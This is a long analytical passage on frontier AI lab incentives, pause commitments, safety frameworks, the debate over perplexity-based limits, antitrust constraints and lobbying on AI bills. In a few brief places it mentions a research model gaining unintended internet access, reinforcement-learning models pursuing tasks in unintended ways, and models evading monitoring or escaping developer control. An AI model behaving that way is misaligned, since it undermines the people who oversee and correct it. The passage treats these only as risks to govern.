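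A computing contract can put pressure on a lab even if the supplier asks for nothing. Labs reserve computing power years ahead and must keep paying for it while they hold a model back. For Anthropic, those payments would be nearly $6 billion a month. Labs also cannot change suppliers quickly, because their engineers adapt software to particular chips and few companies could provide so much computing power at short notice.

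Investors can also pay in stages. Suppose a lab receives $10 billion immediately and will get another $20 billion if its sales reach a target by December. A safety problem found in October could cost the lab that $20 billion, even if the investor has no seat on the board. SoftBank used a condition of this kind to press OpenAI to restructure.

Some partners take a share of a lab's revenue. OpenAI pays part of its sales to Microsoft, which loses income whenever a product comes out late. A partner with a 20% share would lose $1 billion if a delay cost the lab $5 billion in sales. Unlike a shareholder, the partner is paid even in years when the lab makes a loss, so it has less reason to care about the lab's costs.

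Suppliers also depend on the labs. A supplier that has built data centres for one lab would lose a great deal if that lab failed or caused a disaster, and a customer worth hundreds of billions of dollars is hard to pressure. Anthropic can also use the competition between Amazon and Google to bargain with both. Large suppliers could promote safety by supplying computing power only to labs that accept outside testing, although this would give two or three companies even more control over the industry.

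Google competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it. When chips are scarce, Google has a reason to give its own lab priority. But it profits if Anthropic succeeds, so it loses less by coming second to Anthropic. In the simple racing model, this lowers Google's enmity and makes the race a little safer.

### Opening ownership to the world

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote that racing model, wants to use the same effect between countries. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI, with shares that people and governments all over the world can buy. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate these companies but promise not to seize them, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

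Bostrom's most detailed example is a single company, AGI Corp. Anyone may buy its basic shares, while shares with more votes go to founders and to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. No country may hold more than, say, 20%. To make a seizure harder, the company could put data centres in several countries, and foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys needed to keep the data centres in the United States running. If those data centres needed signed messages from at least six of fifteen governments, at least ten would have to withhold theirs to shut the data centres down.

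Bostrom gives three main reasons for the plan. Courts and governments already know how to protect property, whereas a new institution for AGI would be untested. Influential people who own shares would have a personal interest in defending the company's rights. The plan is also close to what already exists, so it could start quickly, while an international laboratory might need years of negotiation.

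Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than a project owned by the American government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If only Americans owned the national project, in equal shares, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that it is between 0.90 and 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Both are extremely unequal, but he replies that pension funds, charities and governments could buy shares on behalf of people who cannot afford them.

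Letting a rival country buy shares in the leading company would probably reduce the danger of a race only slightly. Suppose the rival starts with an enmity of 1, and buying 20% of the company lowers this to 0.8. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the most safety it could choose without being overtaken would rise from 0.20 to 0.25. Bostrom accepts that China would probably continue its own projects, because the United States might restrict exports of the best systems whoever owned the shares. He claims only that rivals would have even more reason to compete with an American national project or a privately held company.

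Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. Anthropic and SpaceX both went public in 2026, which brought the industry closer to Bostrom's model, but small groups of insiders kept control. Foreign governments do have one option at Anthropic, since they could easily afford the $2 million of shares needed to sue over its public benefit duties.

The most serious objection to the plan is that it could give powerful people a reason to oppose safety measures. Bostrom wants them to own shares so that they will resist any attempt to seize the company. But a strict safety rule or a long halt to development would also lower the value of their shares, and they could use their influence to prevent it. The host government would keep its legal power to stop a dangerous system, but every politician, pension fund and foreign ally that invested would make that power harder to use. Bostrom also admits that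 regulation may be too slow if AI improves very quickly, in which case a great deal would depend on the few people running the company. He suggests placing government representatives inside it, which could help if they had the authority to stop work and no shares of their own.

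## Promises to slow down, stop or help a rival

Owners, founders and trustees can all change their minds when a delay becomes expensive. A lab can make that harder by promising in advance, for example, to stop training if a model fails a test, or to wait if its rivals wait too. Competitors also learn what to expect from the lab. In Askell and colleagues' model, with the fines in place, a company took care only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. A promise that raised its estimate of that chance from 40% to 60% would change its behaviour.

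The rival has to believe the promise. Suppose breaking it would earn a lab $1 billion, but getting caught would cost the lab $3 billion in fines and lost customers. If outsiders have a 20% chance of noticing, the expected cost is $600 million, so the lab gains by breaking its promise. At 50%, the expected cost rises to $1.5 billion, and the lab does better to keep it. A vague promise is easy to break because nobody can be sure when it applies.

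### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI made the most radical promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI was worried that a race in the last stages of AGI development would leave no time for adequate precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

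In the racing model, OpenAI's promise amounts to zero enmity towards any careful rival. If a leader believed the promise, it could take every precaution it wanted without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it.

But nearly every term in the promise is open to interpretation. OpenAI decides for itself which projects are value-aligned. The trigger is a forecast of the rival's chances, which two well-informed people could put at 30% and 70%. The rival also has to be ahead, so the promise doesn't apply if OpenAI thinks it is level or about to catch up.

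The charter also does not explain what assistance would involve. OpenAI might only have to share its safety research, or it might have to stop training models and hand over its chips. Stopping and handing over chips would be very hard now that Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and OpenAI has agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. The charter commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of capabilities as well, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

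In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the pledge, alongside the profit cap, among the features of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI gave up the cap in 2025, and the new principles it published in April 2026 left out the pledge. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Earlier that month, Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. That view does not fit well with a promise to unite behind one careful project.

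OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, so it had not openly withdrawn the promise. But the charter is not a contract, so a rival could not sue to enforce it. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could treat it as a guide to the charity's mission, and an attorney general might cite it in a dispute about that mission. There is no public sign that either has done so.

By late 2026 Anthropic was an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. Its founders had started it out of concern for safety, it was doing better than OpenAI commercially, and many experts thought that frontier labs were close to AI that could improve itself. OpenAI has not said whether Anthropic meets the charter's description. The closest it is publicly known to have come to joining a rival was in November 2023, when the directors who had dismissed Altman briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. Rivals would be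 unwise to rely on the promise, because OpenAI could now lose most of its business by keeping it and has so far suffered very little for ignoring it.

### What a safety framework commits a lab to

Frontier safety frameworks contain narrower promises, which a lab can keep without giving up its business. Each promise usually has four parts: a dangerous capability, a test for it, the safeguards the lab must have if the model has that capability, and a consequence if those safeguards are not ready. For example, a lab might test whether its model could help a biology student make a weapon. If it could, the lab would need filters to block such requests and security to stop thieves from copying the model. Without them, the lab would not release the model, and might even stop training it.

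The table compares how three labs deal with AI that automates AI research, based on Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Models could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | AI does research entirely by itself, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A model could do all the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at a competitive cost |
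| Test | No fixed test; the company argues its case in a risk report | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold |
| Safeguards | Logs of all important AI development, checks on models' behaviour, research on stronger security | Not yet specified | Strong security, and a written argument that the risk is acceptable |
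| If they are not ready | Delay, but only in certain situations that depend on rivals | Halt development until OpenAI has specified them | No release or large-scale internal use |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains what it means to double the pace of progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold. At twice the pace, a lab would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed only if research done by AI plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend points to still faster progress.

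Outsiders would find it hard to tell when Anthropic had crossed this line. METR estimated that the pace of research progress at Anthropic had doubled as of October 2026, probably mainly because of AI, but the true figure could be anything from a 30% increase to a tripling. That is close to Anthropic's threshold, although the two may not measure quite the same thing. Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. It also kept its own estimate of its algorithmic breakthroughs out of the public version. The company therefore controls much of the evidence about whether the conditions for its promises have been met.

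### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy, published on 19 September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models got ahead of its safety procedures, regardless of what other labs did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that its system of safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

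The next version, of 15 October 2024, kept the rule that Anthropic would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards, but gave the company more discretion. Instead of specifying tests in advance, Anthropic would now argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had made its teams test more often but less well. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

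Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped a promise to work out the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May it decided that its next security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round its safeguards. Anthropic put the standard into effect later that month.

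On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. The new policy says that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one lab paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace and the paused lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

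Many outsiders saw this as a broken commitment, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth much. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to his ship's mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. When the critic accused Anthropic of breaking an earlier promise not to advance the frontier, employees had replied that the scaling policy, unlike that vague understanding, was an explicit commitment.

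Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would achieve little. But people had understood that problem for years when Anthropic made the promise, and the racing model dates from 2013. By 2026 Anthropic had much more to lose by keeping the promise, and competitors have good reason to wonder whether it would abandon its remaining promises if the same became true of them.

Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, and both apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until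 its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is probably the most likely and most dangerous case. Even if each of four rivals independently had an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be only 0.8⁴, or 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

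In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In its July policy, it adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even where neither promise applies. Competitors cannot plan around such a pause, because Anthropic has not committed to it.

A year earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their promises depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change, to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

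Google DeepMind's original framework, from May 2024, said the lab would pause development or release, or take extra steps such as more precise testing, if a model reached a warning level too early. The February 2025 version said that whether the lab adopted these measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. All three labs keep an exception of this kind, so a single careless competitor could give each of them a reason to relax its precautions.

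### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their work in the second half of 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed this work on 1 October. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

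The September pause was a response to a particular failure. OpenAI also now runs its frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it. In November, Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and better security for their weights, the numbers someone would have to copy to steal a model. The company would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,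 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Other research continued, and more than 100 technical staff moved to work on alignment, security and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026).

Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The delay is a small step towards preventing recursive self-improvement without human control, because it gives people time to examine each model before it helps to build the next.

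Amodei called a six-week pause "very substantial", since American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would spend the pause on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter thought an insider would expose such a public deception. The METR employees working at Anthropic may be able to settle the question if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

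### What six weeks achieves

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimates that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group's model simulates how progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The group thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect, and the results vary widely with the assumptions.

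A six-week delay to a new model can set a lab's research back by only a few days. Suppose Anthropic's next model would make research 6% faster than its current model. If the company gets the new model 42 days late, it loses 0.06 × 42, or about 2.5 days of research. Everything else continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use whatever the company's researchers have learned since November. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the project's model.

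The 14-day wait is shorter but could have a larger effect, because it applies again to each new frontier model. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

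These estimates measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a security gap that could have let a foreign government steal its model, the delay will be well worth it, regardless of its effect on when AGI arrives. Lifland also sees value in practising the waiting period, since a lab that has never tried one would have to work out the details in an emergency. But gaining enough time to solve the alignment problem itself would take a much larger slowdown.

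### Proposals for joint limits

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", as Axios reported. They asked the US government to create international tools for slowing development if AI starts to advance beyond human control. Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which probably made it easier for people who disagree about the danger to sign.

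To use such a brake, governments and labs need to agree on when to apply it. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that labs compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, the same as for a random guess among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.08 in this case. The loss over a longer text is the average of the losses for each token. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a loss of (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39,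 which corresponds to a perplexity of 4.

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this ability to predict, and that later training mainly harnesses it. Perplexity also has an advantage over limits on computing power, because it usually falls when a lab uses a more efficient algorithm to build a stronger model with the same number of chips. OpenAI published its own figures to start the process, although they give competitors a clearer idea of its progress.

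A week later, Altman and Brockman built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

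The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Whether a limit restrains anyone depends on where it is set, who checks that labs keep to it, and what happens to a lab that does not. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not specify any of these details for this limit.

### Objections to measuring perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks.

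A limit on loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining, above all through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which use four OpenAI models and a general capability score that Anthropic calculated. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

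Kaplan thinks a lab could also cheat, at almost no cost, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as strong. Even accurately reported figures can mislead. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 260, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 100. The first has a loss of 2.0 per token and a perplexity of about 7.4, while the second has a loss of 2.6 and a perplexity of about 13.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in training data also make comparisons between labs difficult, and suggests that the trend within one family of models may be more useful at first.

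Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this riskier, because a model rewarded for completing tasks may learn to pursue them in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. As Mowshowitz observes, they show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. However, the loss has fallen steeply since then, and a limit would have more effect now than in 2024.

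Kaplan would measure three things alongside loss: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three are closer to the actual danger than loss is, but they are harder to measure and easier to argue about. Anthropic restricted what METR could examine and publish about the third. Labs could start by reporting all four measures to evaluators inside each company, and decide later which should trigger a delay. Lifland's group would rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research, partly because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about whether a particular model is safe.

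### Why labs will not slow far alone

Labs that favour slowing down refuse to slow down much on their own. OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed to keep cautious labs from falling behind. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes Anthropic can build it safely. He says the company would stop if it came to believe it could not.

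A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this reasoning with numbers. If a lab thinks AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well in its own hands but only 60% in a rival's, stopping alone looks like the worse choice. But every lab can make the same calculation with itself as the careful one. The calculation also assumes that the rival's odds stay the same after the leader stops. If the leader's stopping gave everyone an extra year, and that raised the rival's odds from 60% to 85%, stopping would be the better choice.

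The argument is much weaker against short delays. A lab that is three months ahead can wait six weeks and still be in front, and by Amodei's figures American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An individual lab can therefore delay for weeks or perhaps a few months. Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any lab's lead. It wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If those failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

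### Whether competition law stands in the way

Labs that agreed to slow down together could be breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release no new models for six months, they would be restricting supply, and a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

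A lab may legally delay its own models for as long as it likes. Several labs may adopt similar limits if each decides independently, though a court could infer a secret agreement from messages between them. Competitors can also write safety standards together, and judges usually weigh the benefits of such standards against any harm to competition. Pachocki's idea, as Kaplan describes it, is for labs to adopt common limits individually, which is legally safer than signing a pact to hold back products.

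Government involvement would further reduce the antitrust risk of a joint slowdown. Labs can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, but its answer does not bind private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act lets federal officials approve certain voluntary agreements and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also impose the same limits on every lab, which would make an agreement unnecessary. In 2026 the labs agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to establish safety standards and best practices, according to a statement by Altman that Mowshowitz quotes. The accord gives them a forum to discuss common limits, but the White House cannot exempt them from the Sherman Act by itself.

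## Shaping laws and elections

A law that bound every lab would spare them the antitrust risk of agreeing among themselves to slow down, and it would keep careful labs from losing ground to careless ones. As Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei wrote in November of that year that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. He argued that "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk even if every other lab operated safely.

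Some Republican leaders reply that the labs can be careful without waiting for Congress. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. David Sacks, who built the Trump administration's hands-off policy, told Amodei to "stop pretending" he needed anyone else's permission, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. Labs take some precautions on their own, but the racing models suggest that they will take fewer when caution could make them lose the lead.

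### How labs influence laws

Lab executives testify to legislators, who rarely see unreleased models and need to hear about new dangers early. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later, when OpenAI had far more to lose from a delay, he told senators it would be "disastrous" to require approval before release.

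Labs also help draft bills, because a small error in a definition can exempt dangerous systems from a law. California's SB 53, for example, applies to models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient, a model that needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 0.4 × 10²⁶, and the law would no longer apply to it. Engineers who train models are likely to notice this kind of problem before legislators do.

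Lobbying can help a safety bill by showing that at least one company could accept it. In 2024 Amodei believed that California's governor would almost certainly veto SB 1047, a stricter bill, unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. He explained this in a long post in December 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026).

Labs can use joint bodies to agree on methods that a law might later require. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop shared safety practices. General trade associations are less useful to a lab that wants regulation, because they represent many companies and may oppose a bill that one member supports.

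Campaign money can protect politicians who vote for safety rules. Without it, a legislator who sponsors such a bill may have little help against millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

Opponents of regulation can use all these methods just as effectively. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin at the industry's expense and met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

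### What each lab did

Several labs put their views on state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, in writing. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August and said that it supported federal regulation. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the matter but doubted that it would. More than two years later, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety.

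On the same day, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic had asked for amendments a few weeks earlier, and it judged the new text to be halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. The amended bill no longer created a state agency. It also stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties for poor precautions before they had caused harm or an imminent danger.

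Amodei now says he personally wrote several alternative designs for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors, drafted most of the letter proposing amendments and telephoned Governor Newsom. Anthropic was willing to accept a weaker bill to improve the chance of one becoming law. Newsom still vetoed the bill that September.

Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern. Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint.

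People without a lab to protect also disagreed about SB 1047, so opposition to the bill is not proof of commercial motives. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that developers would not need the government's permission to train a model. But House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw substantial problems with the bill after it was amended.

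The table compares the labs' positions on this bill and on four later measures. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with its AI Act. Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

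| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Opposed | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Sent a letter of concern | Sent a letter of concern | Musk supported it |
| SB 53 (law, 2025) | Asked California to accept compliance with EU or federal rules instead | Endorsed | Its trade groups opposed it | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | No known position |
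| RAISE Act (law, 2025) | Supported the final version | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | Its trade groups opposed it | The AI Alliance, which it co-founded, opposed it | No known position |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed, with reservations | Refused to sign | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |
| Federal preemption | In favour | Against, unless a strong federal standard replaces state laws | In favour | In favour | No known position |

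On all five measures, Anthropic was at least as favourable to regulation as OpenAI, Google or Meta. But labs also found it easier to support laws that required less of them. SB 53 requires no outside audit and lets each company write its own framework, as the leading labs were already doing. OpenAI supported the RAISE Act after Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. A lab gives up little by endorsing a law that requires what it already does, although the law makes it harder to stop later.

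Musk may have had more than one motive for supporting SB 1047. He had warned about AI for a decade, and the bill would have covered his own company, xAI. But xAI was then well behind OpenAI and might have gained from a law that slowed the leaders down.

### What labs asked for in private

In 2023 Altman toured the world calling for AI regulation. Documents TIME obtained from the European Commission showed that OpenAI had privately argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The EU's final AI Act did not automatically class general-purpose models as high-risk, though it gave their developers separate duties. OpenAI could reply that it had wanted strict rules only for much more powerful systems, a distinction Altman often made in public.

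Google has worked on state laws about chatbot safety, which matter most for children and other vulnerable users. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies tried to write these laws in ways that exempted some of their main products. An exemption in a law that a company claims to support is harder for voters to notice than open opposition, which would leave a public record.

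### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic published its own framework for federal legislation in June 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as very slow to act. The framework would require labs to publish risk reports at least every six months and to hire evaluators with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder, a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop labs from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Congress would override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

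On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises its main provisions. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to order the block.

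Independent evaluators would have to warn the department of an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Labs could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

Many of the bill's critics were AI safety advocates. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's bill was much weaker. It let evaluators certify themselves without meeting any standard or holding a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organisation, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

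Judges would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. They would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, noted that the bill did not require them to consider the harm from leaving the model available. For example, blocking a model might cost its developer and users $2 billion, while leaving it available might carry a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster, or $5 billion in expected damage. A court that weighed both would block the model. The government would have to prove the danger, so the judge would hear about it, but the wording would still favour the developer. A 1% chance also might not count as an imminent risk.

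Anthropic's draft would also override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Anthropic's draft would go further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they already were.

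Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. That is an odd choice for a company whose chief executive had just compared political institutions to Treebeard, a slow-moving character in The Lord of the Rings. Hashim still thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

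### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic at first defended the text. A spokesperson said it represented the June framework and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the text was hard to reconcile with the framework's promises about evaluators and state laws.

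Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, then gave a longer answer. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said the company would rewrite the section on preemption to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would not support a bill without preemption, so Anthropic had to offer something on it.

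He defended the role of the courts as protection against abuse, comparing it to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. He thinks the government should be able to withdraw a dangerous model immediately and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible.

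Cimino also said that the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people came from California law. That law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for and report. Anthropic's draft, though, would use them to determine when the government could step in, so a high threshold would do more damage. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably have fallen short of both. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

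In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes but said he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. He wrote that he would have read every word of a real bill twice and spent weeks in Washington. The draft is therefore weak evidence of what he wanted, but congressional staff could have copied its wording into a law whether or not he had read it.

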